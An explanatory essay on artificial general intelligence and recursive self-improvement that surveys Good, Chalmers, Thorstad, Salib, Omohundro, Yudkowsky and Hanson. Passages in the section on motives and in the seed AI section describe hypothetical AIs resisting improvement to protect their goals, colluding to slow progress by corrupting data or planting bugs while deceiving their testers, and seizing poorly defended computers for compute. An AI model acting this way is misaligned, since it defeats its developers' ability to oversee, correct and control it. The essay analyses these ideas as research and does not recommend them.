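# Artificial general intelligence and recursive self-improvement as thresholds of AI autonomy

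## What the two terms mean and what counts as autonomy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement raises the ability to make the next one. AGI is defined by the level of ability a system has at a given moment, while RSI unfolds over time and may involve a series of systems. Companies, forecasters and lawmakers treat both as milestones. Neither definition implies that AI no longer depends on people, although many of them use either term as shorthand for that.

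Attention has lately moved from AGI to RSI. When OpenAI published two pieces about RSI on the same day in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he thought RSI was "their new AGI". He defines RSI loosely, as "when AI systems help train their successors".

### A level and a process

Authors disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the level at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to exceed people at many tasks already, since current models are superhuman in some areas and weak in others. Citing the same unevenness, Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" in a 2026 essay and argues that AI will probably meet the various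 definitions at widely separate times. One definition she collects, from OpenAI, requires "highly autonomous systems", while the DeepMind definition does not require autonomy. Because definitions vary so much, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, could announce in March 2026 that AGI already exists, while recent research papers held that it does not (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*).

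RSI is narrower than self-improvement in general. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) defines improvement as recursive when the means of improving also improve, so that gains can compound. A chatbot that corrects its own draft produces a better draft but does not get better at correcting. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Nearly all the surveyed papers study the bounded kind.

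Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can level off or accelerate. Suppose one round of work makes a system 10% better at AI research, and each later round brings half the gain of the round before. The total gain levels off a little above 20%. If each round instead brings a larger gain than the one before, progress accelerates and may lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome is possible and call RSI's dynamics "poorly understood".

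Since ability and process are different things, a system can have both, either or neither:

| | Does not improve itself | Improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Not general** | A spam filter | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself |
| **General** | Imagined: an assistant that does most office work as well as a typical person and takes no part in AI research | Imagined: a system of the same breadth that designs and trains a better successor, which then does the same |

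AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. As it improved, its games became better training data, which improved it further. Within days it could beat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the best human players, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts. The loop was recursive only in its data, though, because the learning method stayed as its designers wrote it. Its skill was also limited to Go. A more contentious example of self-improvement without general intelligence would be a system that excels at AI research but is mediocre at everything else. Nobody has settled whether such a system could improve itself much before it became general.

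### Two senses of "self"

In self-rewriting, one system changes its own program or thinking methods and continues as the same system. In successor-building, AI systems design and train the next, separate system. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls self-rewriting "hard" RSI and successor-building "easy" RSI. In an example from the discussion under the post, GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy RSI. GPT-5 turning itself into a different kind of network without losing what it had learned would be hard RSI. The post's author suspects that hard RSI may not be possible for neural networks, because the model would have to replace parts of its own architecture without destroying what it knows.

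The author also sees a difference in safety, because a successor may have goals its builder did not want, while a system that rewrites itself keeps its own goals. But this is true only because the post defines self-rewriting as a change that preserves memories and goals. A real system that edited itself might not preserve them. One commenter asked how a new version of oneself differs from a successor, and another thought the whole matter "more of a continuum".

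The commenters are right about current agents. An agent usually consists of a model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The agent can edit its harness without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, and it is a much smaller change than a change of architecture.

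When AI systems build their successors, the "self" in "self-improvement" can hardly mean an individual system. Genewein and colleagues use the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats an entire AI research and development system as the unit that improves, including the processes that evaluate, train and deploy new models. That system can include people, so calling a process self-improvement does not specify how many people still work in it.

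### What "without human intervention" covers

Companies differ on how much human involvement recursive self-improvement (RSI) allows. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, some count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others reserve the term for AI that pursues this goal fully autonomously. By the looser definition, RSI has been under way for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter one, applying the term to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. RSI in this sense has not begun, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not reached that point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a position between these two in 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him describing researchers' use of AI to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which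 he distinguished from an AI updating its own code without human involvement.

Even the strict usage does not require independence from people. Toner lists fully automated AI research and self-sufficient AI as separate milestones, where self-sufficient AI would not need people "for energy, chips, or anything else". A laboratory with no human researchers would still depend on people to supply its electricity.

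It helps to split the human part of an improvement cycle into five contributions:

- People set the goal. They choose the problem and what will count as better. Anthropic reports that its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.
- People do the steps, such as writing code and running experiments. AI has gone furthest here: Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026.
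- People judge the result, or build a test that judges it for them.
- People approve the change, deciding whether a new version goes into use. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that traces errors and retrains the model automatically, while evaluation and deployment gates still control which version reaches production.
- People supply chips, power and money. Genewein and colleagues note that fully automated AI research would still need all of these, because it has to train models and run experiments.

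An engineer might leave an agent to work overnight on a script that trains a small language model. She tells it to make the script run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs and times it, keeps any version that is faster and passes the checks, then repeats the process. By morning, it has made 200 attempts and the script runs three times as fast. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic gives every new model a similar test.

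The agent did all the steps alone. The system judged each attempt by running checks and timing it, but people had written the checks and chosen speed as the measure. The engineer set the goal, and she will decide in the morning whether to adopt the new script. If she had told the system to adopt the fastest version automatically, her approval would not have been needed. Her employer paid for the chips and electricity. Despite the agent's autonomy, the night's work was not recursive, because the small model now trains faster but the agent is no better at tuning than it was the evening before. The work would be recursive only if the faster script helped train the agent's successor.

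Of the five, judging needs the closest look, because a loop can lose its human judges and still have an outside check. For example, a program that checks mathematical proofs can reject a false one without human involvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes a system that needs less human labour from one that is "epistemically closed", meaning that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of its own work, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows that order.

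Much of AI research produces results that can't be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents coped with the engineering but failed to change course when an approach had plainly stopped working. The experiment covered only one generation of models in one set-up, so it is weak evidence about any permanent limit, but it does show that agents can carry out the steps of research and still judge them poorly.

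Loop closure is the degree to which an improvement cycle runs without human steps. Chen and colleagues grade it by who validates a change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the validation signal is automatic, but people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. Most work they surveyed has a human on the loop. Their scale doesn't cover other human contributions, so a loop they would call closed may still get its goal and power supply from people.

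The roles people keep matter as much as how many people remain. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* describes a campaign in which software proposed, built and evaluated candidate code in parallel. The top layer was a human team of one researcher and the software's developers. People had withdrawn from most of the steps but still improved the method of improvement, which is the part that makes the process recursive.

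People can also stay involved in AI research without slowing self-improvement much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines "operational closure" in its own way, as the fraction of a gain in AI's research ability that turns into more productive AI research. If better models could in principle double research productivity but slow reviews and queues for chips waste most of that gain, operational closure is low. It can be high even with many people at work, provided they evaluate and incorporate the AI's contributions efficiently, so claiming that RSI is rapid is different from claiming that it happens without people.

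### Able to act alone, or allowed to

A person may remain in the cycle because AI cannot replace her, or because someone has decided it should not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A highly capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching has high autonomy.

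*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates an agent's ability and its permission on separate five-level scales. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, which limits how much they may permit. They then choose a permission level by weighing the possible damage, whether anyone can reverse it, and who would answer for it. The levels range from a person invoking the agent for each task to the agent running operations within policies that people set. A coding agent and an equally able agent controlling a chemical plant can receive different permissions, because code changes are easy to reverse and commands to the plant are not. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the lower three levels.

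The same gap could exist in AI development. A company might have a model that can run the whole improvement cycle but still require an engineer to approve its work. An outsider would see that a human was involved but could not tell whether the cycle could run without her. Published tests would not help much, because most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

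### Questions to put to each case

AGI and RSI could be linked in three ways that are easy to confuse. AGI might be sufficient for RSI, meaning that every AGI would lead to RSI. It might be necessary, meaning that RSI could never happen without AGI. RSI might also tend to produce AGI, even if it didn't always do so.

The argument that AGI is sufficient for recursive self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. An AGI at the level of the median person is much weaker, since the median person cannot do AI research. Genewein and colleagues still find it plausible that AGI would speed up the research, because many copies of it could run at high speed. Even so, ability alone does not start the process, because somebody also has to permit the work and pay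 for the chips, unless the system can get around both requirements.

RSI does not require AGI when the loop is confined to one game, as AlphaGo Zero shows. When the loop runs through AI research as a whole, whether it requires AGI depends on how much breadth the research demands. For example, a system might write excellent training code but be unable to judge which experiments are worth running.

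Writers disagree more about what RSI tends to produce. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will become superhuman at the engineering within a few years, but doubts that this will make them "dramatically different in nature". Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. Reed and Patel could both be right, because automating AI research could make that outcome likely without guaranteeing it. All three are discussing abilities well above the median person's, so even if Lambert or Reed is right, RSI might still lead to AGI in the more modest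 sense.

For every case, whatever its author believes about the links, we should also ask which of the five contributions humans no longer make, and whether this is because AI can now make it or because people chose to stop.

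## I. J. Good's argument that general intelligence leads to self-improvement

Good's 1965 argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper about brains and meaning. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote mainly about how a network of artificial neurons might store and recall ideas. Early in the paper, though, he defined an ultraintelligent machine and drew a conclusion from the definition. In steps, he argued that:

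1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

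The fourth step does not follow from the third alone, because a machine might design better machines than people can and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds the assumption that people built the first such machine, which makes it one of the machines people can design. If it is a better designer than people are, it can design something better than any machine they can design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and so on. The argument works only if "better designer" means one that can produce a better machine. A system that designed equally good machines in half the time would also outperform human designers, but it would not start the sequence.

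Good also moved from what the machine "could" do to what would "unquestionably" happen. The second follows from the first only if the machine has the resources to do the designing, the gains do not shrink to nothing, and the machine does the work, either to pursue its own goals or because people tell it to.

### From a human-level machine to Good's machine

Good's machine is well beyond AGI because it far surpasses the cleverest person at everything. His four steps therefore do not apply to an AGI at the level of the median person.

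Good knew that a machine with human-level intelligence would not yet be ultraintelligent, but he thought more money would make up the difference. He mentioned B. V. Bowden's remark on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered, without giving a calculation, that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

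Good came closer to giving a reason in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved creatures in human form. He inferred that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate the Newton machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

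In both versions, people pay for and build the bigger machine, and self-improvement begins only once it has at least Newton's ability. People then stop doing the design work but keep other roles. Somebody asks the machine for the new design, and Good wanted the United Nations to control the single machine that he hoped would result.

In the 1950s, Good had set a lower bar than a machine that beats people at everything. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably go from being man's inferior to his superior when it could do its own programming. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, asked only for a machine "good enough" for people to set it to work on designing a better one. Programming seems to have been too low a bar, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code and recursive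 self-improvement in the company's strict sense has not begun.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as the average person, which makes it close to AGI in the DeepMind sense. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

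1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, again within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Good's reasoning supports only the step from AI+ to AI++. For the earlier step, from human-level AI to AI+, Chalmers instead relies on the expectation that people will create AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is not extendible either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning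 probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. Human designers might still hit a limit at exactly the human level, but Chalmers sees little reason to expect such a coincidence.

He writes that "we" have the capacity to extend the method. An AGI could sit unused on a server while its makers improved the training algorithm and produced something more intelligent. The step from AGI to AI+ therefore need not involve any self-improvement. On this account, RSI follows AGI because people continue the research that produced AGI, and AI takes over the design of its successors only after it surpasses the best human designers.

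The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again, and 49 such rounds multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. If the gains halve with each round, as in the earlier example, progress stalls. Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. To support it, he argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

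Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability, not just general intelligence, if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that ability. Programming might be such an ability. A series of machines could then become extraordinary programmers, but whether they also became better at science or at making peace would depend on how closely those abilities correlate with programming ability. Chalmers suspects that enough of them do, but he calls the extent of the correlation an open question. If it is weak, RSI could greatly improve machines' programming without producing AGI. Chalmers also accepts that the process could in principle start from a system well below human level, an idea that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed under the name "seed AI".

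### Whether a human-level system could do the research

People have general intelligence but have not improved their own brains much, which is some evidence that general intelligence is not enough for self-improvement. Education helps, and some drugs may. But nobody can directly rewrite a brain, and a person who did become more intelligent could not copy the change to another person's brain.

An AGI would be better off in some of these respects, because its makers could copy its weights, alter them and train them further. But an AGI might know as little about its own weights as a person knows about her neurons. AI systems may eventually become smart enough to understand and edit "their own mess of weights", according to *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Until then, an AGI would have to improve AI much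 as people do, by training new models and testing them. RSI is therefore more likely to begin with an AI building its successor than with an AI editing its own weights.

The law professor Peter Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that only a handful of people can advance the state of the art in AI. An AGI at the level of the median person could not do so. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, defines AGI more strictly, as a machine that no human can outdo at any cognitive task. Such a machine would be as good at AI research as the best human researcher. Some of the disagreement over whether AGI is sufficient for recursive self-improvement therefore comes from different definitions of AGI.

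Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but large organisations design modern AI systems, using many specialists and a great deal of computing power. Even a machine as good as the best researcher would not match such an organisation, and adding one to its staff would not speed up its work much.

The usual reply is that a company that has trained an AGI would run many copies of it. It could run as many as its chips allow, and may be able to run each of them much faster than a person thinks. A thousand copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as ten thousand people. Expertise would also spread more easily, because the company could train one copy to expert level and duplicate it, whereas every human researcher has to study for years. Good had a version of this idea in 1962. He expected intelligent machines to communicate so closely that they could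 act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech. Salib, who doubts that AI systems would choose to improve themselves, still accepts that millions of human-level systems could together amount to a superintelligence if people let them coordinate freely.

This reply addresses the size of organisations better than it addresses skill. If a system cannot tell which experiments are worth running, its copies cannot either. In the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio describes, agents continued with approaches that had plainly stopped working, and a thousand more agents of the same kind would probably have done the same. Training might fix this weakness, but that is a further assumption, because a system can match the median person at most tasks without being able to reach the top in any of them. The copies also need chips, both for themselves and for their experiments.

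### Whether the gains would continue

AGI systems that can do expert research might still improve AI for only a few rounds and then stall. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that growth will then accelerate and continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Because fast growth seldom lasts, he thinks that anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence. One of his examples is a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to an infinite population in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

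Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into it. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and even a better angler is eventually left with the hard ones.

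He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In a laboratory, the slow tenth might be building a data centre or having a person approve each new model. Physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms will also slow progress in hardware.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating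 a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in those odds. Chalmers had already conceded that an explosion on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly vanish on another, such as a logarithmic one. It is more informative to ask what the systems can do, and in this case whether they can do AI research.

Thorstad is more persuasive about Turing. Chalmers's example comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it is poor evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. It also treats general intelligence and the ability to design computers as one. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If so, general intelligence could rise without a proportionate rise in the ability to design AI, and the argument from AGI to RSI depends on that ability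 rising. Thorstad makes a related complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that AI would become easier to improve as it became more intelligent. Bostrom used Moore's law as a guide and assumed that roughly constant effort had produced it, but the effort had risen steeply.

Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad notes that several of them build falling research productivity into their models. Unlike a new drug, better AI adds to the research workforce when AI research is automated, so the workforce and the difficulty rise together. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes twelve months, and each doubling lets AI do twice as much research per month. If every doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If every doubling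 needs three times as much research as the last, they take eighteen months and twenty-seven. Progress speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second, although ideas get harder to find in both. We can't tell from drug and crop research which case applies to AI, and the example leaves out any shortage of chips.

Thorstad's argument also leaves room for RSI on a smaller scale. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. AI systems could build several generations of successors, each better at research than the last, before the gains became too small to matter. That would be RSI without an intelligence explosion, but it might still be enough to turn a median-level AGI into one that outperforms most experts.

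### Whether the system would want to improve

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that nearly any goal-directed system would want to improve itself, because a more capable version would be better at achieving its goals. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that being smarter probably helps with anything a system might want, so AIs that can improve themselves "probably will". If that is right, people would not need to ask an AGI to start RSI, and might have trouble preventing it.

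Omohundro also expected such systems to protect their goals from change. If they do, an improvement that might alter a system's goals is a danger to that system, and Salib argues that the danger will usually outweigh the benefit. An AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same problem that worries people, which is that the new system may pursue goals its builder did not intend.

Salib's example is an AI whose makers reward it for producing paper clips. During training, it earns the reward by bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting the clips is faster, and comes to value casting. The factory owner now has more paper clips, but from the first AI's point of view, its successor is wasting metal. Since nobody can yet read a system's learned goals from its weights, the first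 AI could not simply copy its goals into the successor. Even an exact copy might be a rival, because the "I" in "the metal that I bend" refers to a different machine in each copy.

According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous, improving itself, and making an improved system keep its goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a system's goals. An AI would therefore see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could preserve its goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

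Part of Salib's evidence is that GPT-4 could explain the danger when asked. But a model can explain an argument without acting on it, and GPT-4 could presumably also have explained Omohundro's argument. Salib limits his claim to systems that have goals of their own and know it, so it doesn't cover AI tools that people use to improve AI if those tools aren't aware of having any goals.

Some kinds of improvement put a system's goals at little risk. Good discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Salib agrees that better hardware is a fairly safe improvement for an AI to make, but he thinks a much faster system might develop new priorities. He also thinks people would have a good chance of noticing an AI that was building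 a chip factory. However, the AI doesn't need a factory if people supply the chips. Retraining is riskier for the system because it can change its goals along with its abilities, even when the result still counts as the same system.

A more serious difficulty for both Omohundro and Salib is that the AI may not get to decide whether it improves itself. A commenter in the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively…* predicts that once AIs are able to improve themselves, "their makers will have them do it", and adds that this has in some ways already started. A reluctant AI would then have to defy its developers. Salib considers this possible, and suggests that a few capable AIs could agree to hold progress back, and could corrupt researchers' data or plant bugs in their code. That would take much more than reluctance, since the AIs would have to deceive the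 people who run and test them. Refusing might not even serve their goals. If the company will replace a model anyway, the model's best chance of passing on its goals may be to help build the replacement.

Motives therefore don't settle whether AGI leads to RSI. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to think a system is more likely to start improving itself without instructions, and Salib's gives a reason it might not. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation, in people or in machines, was most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. But he noted that a single machine that greatly valued creating better machines might be enough to start one if it came before other advanced systems, which might otherwise be able to stop it.

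### When AGI would be enough

A weaker form of Good's argument holds. AGI makes recursive self-improvement possible if people can train it to do AI research at the level of specialists, and if there are enough chips to run many copies and their experiments. Each generation must also be better than the last at building its successor. For progress to accelerate, research ability must grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Someone must also direct the systems to do this work, or the systems must start it themselves without anyone stopping them. Defining AGI as a system that matches the median person guarantees none of these conditions, and defining it as one that matches the best person at every task guarantees only the research skill.

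Whether an AGI improves itself may depend as much on permission as on ability. A commenter on the forum post *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an AI system's impact may depend less on its raw intelligence than on the autonomy and authority it can acquire. For instance, a company could sell an AGI that does accounting, legal drafting and customer service as well as a typical employee, but keep it away from AI research. It might do so because regulators forbid such work, or because it earns more by using its chips to serve customers. As long as every other developer did the same, AGI would exist without recursive self-improvement.

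## Self-improvement before general intelligence: Yudkowsky's seed AI and Drexler's AI services

Good's argument begins with a machine more intelligent than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler each described how self-improvement could start much earlier. Yudkowsky imagined a single crude mind that rewrites itself until it becomes capable. Drexler imagined many narrow programs that together automate AI research, although none improves itself. They also disagreed about how much of the work people would keep doing.

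### A crude mind that edits itself

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, uses the name seed AI for a system that its makers design to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. It would start far below human level, but it would not start narrow. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence comes from many parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. Programmers would therefore have to build a simple version of every part and get them all working together, which would give them a "complete but imbecilic mind". Development would then go roughly as follows:

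1. Programmers give the AI small parts of itself to improve, each with a clear measure of success, such as how quickly it finds a stored memory. They still do nearly all the work.
2. Once the AI has improved a part, the quality of that part depends on the AI's own ability. If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent, it can go back and improve the part again.
3. The AI comes to understand more of its design. At first it can only speed up code without changing what the code does. Later it learns what each piece is for, and eventually how the pieces produce intelligence. It can then invent methods of its own, though the programmers may still invent better ones.
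4. At some point, using up the improvements it can see makes the AI intelligent enough to see new ones. Progress can then continue without the programmers.

Yudkowsky thought an AI might become better than its programmers at programming while still being worse than people at most other things. People did not evolve to write code, and he compared a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex. An AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, might need only modest general intelligence to program better than people do. He also expected that getting better at learning or self-improvement would tend to raise a system's other abilities, so the result would be a mind with broad abilities at human level and beyond.

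With seed AI, self-improvement therefore comes before AGI but after a primitive kind of general intelligence. Yudkowsky allowed that "in theory" the process might not need even this primitive intelligence, since evolution produced human minds without thinking. He still considered a general mind the best place to start.

People would write the first version and choose the first measures of success, but by the fourth step the AI would be doing the work and judging it. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might also stop depending on its makers for computing power, by renting more computers or taking over poorly defended ones on the internet.

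### Why Yudkowsky expected a break with the past

That suggestion comes from his blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In those posts, recursive self-improvement means an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, the methods by which it remembers, learns and reasons.

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a chess program. If it succeeds, it still thinks no better than before. Now suppose the task is to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories than the one the AI itself uses. It can install the new method and will then have a better memory the next time it works on its own design.

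Ordinary learning does not have this effect. A student who learns calculus can solve more problems and may find physics easier, but her brain still forms memories in the same way. Yudkowsky says the same of humanity. Farming fed more inventors and science gave them better methods, while the human brain hardly changed. He calls self-improvement weak when knowledge accumulates but the ability of the mind adding to it stays constant, and strong when the gains also increase that ability.

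He compares the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year and an investor spends the money, she has received $500 after fifty years. If she reinvests every payment at the same rate, she has gained about $11,600. When she spends the interest, her total return grows in a straight line, *y = mt*, where *m* is the rate of payment and *t* is time. When she reinvests it, the rate of growth depends on the amount she already has, *dy/dt = my*, which gives the exponential curve *y = e^(mt)*. Yudkowsky uses these equations to show why a trend from before the feedback existed is a poor guide to what happens afterwards, though he does not think equations this simple could describe a real AI.

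The feedback does not guarantee fast progress, because each round may bring smaller gains than the last. Yudkowsky thought a self-rewriting AI would almost certainly either stall or shoot past human level within weeks or hours, because steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, changed some of its own rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules, but stalled when it ran out of useful changes.

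Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that the returns from improving intelligence need not shrink. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees. This suggests that better designs remained available up to the human level, but the evidence comes from a single evolutionary line, and we can infer little from it about what lies beyond that level.

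The argument also leaves the timescale open, because growth per round does not determine how long a round takes. If every improvement requires a three-month training run, the process could grow with each round and still take years to make much progress. A timescale of weeks or hours would be plausible only if the AI could make and test most changes quickly, as it might when editing ordinary code.

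### Hanson's case for many small contributions

Hanson objected mainly to the idea that one project could pull so far ahead of everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on this plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals their first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

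Hanson doubted that a few missing insights held Engelbart back. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. In a 2010 post he argued that a city works well when people get many details right, so nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that suddenly dominates the world. He thought that minds, which are also full of parts that depend on one another, would improve gradually. He also expected other projects to copy some of what a leader discovered. He thought similar copying was why farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions.

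Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's process was not recursive enough, because better tools helped the team but did not improve the brains that designed the tools. He also doubted that a crowd can substitute well for a single large mind. Four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, and a thousand scientists who have each read a share of a field's papers cannot connect the contents the way one scientist who had read them all could.

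Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about a system that can change how it thinks, but better evidence that a clever self-improvement loop doesn't remove the need for detailed work. A seed AI would still have to find the thousands of small insights, and it would need a community unless it could find and test them itself. Hanson continued to think this unlikely. In a later book, quoted by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, he argued that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research.

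### Drexler's network of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) also describes improvement as the work of many contributors, but most of them could be programs. He argues that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research and development, and that each task it takes over speeds up the work of automating the others.

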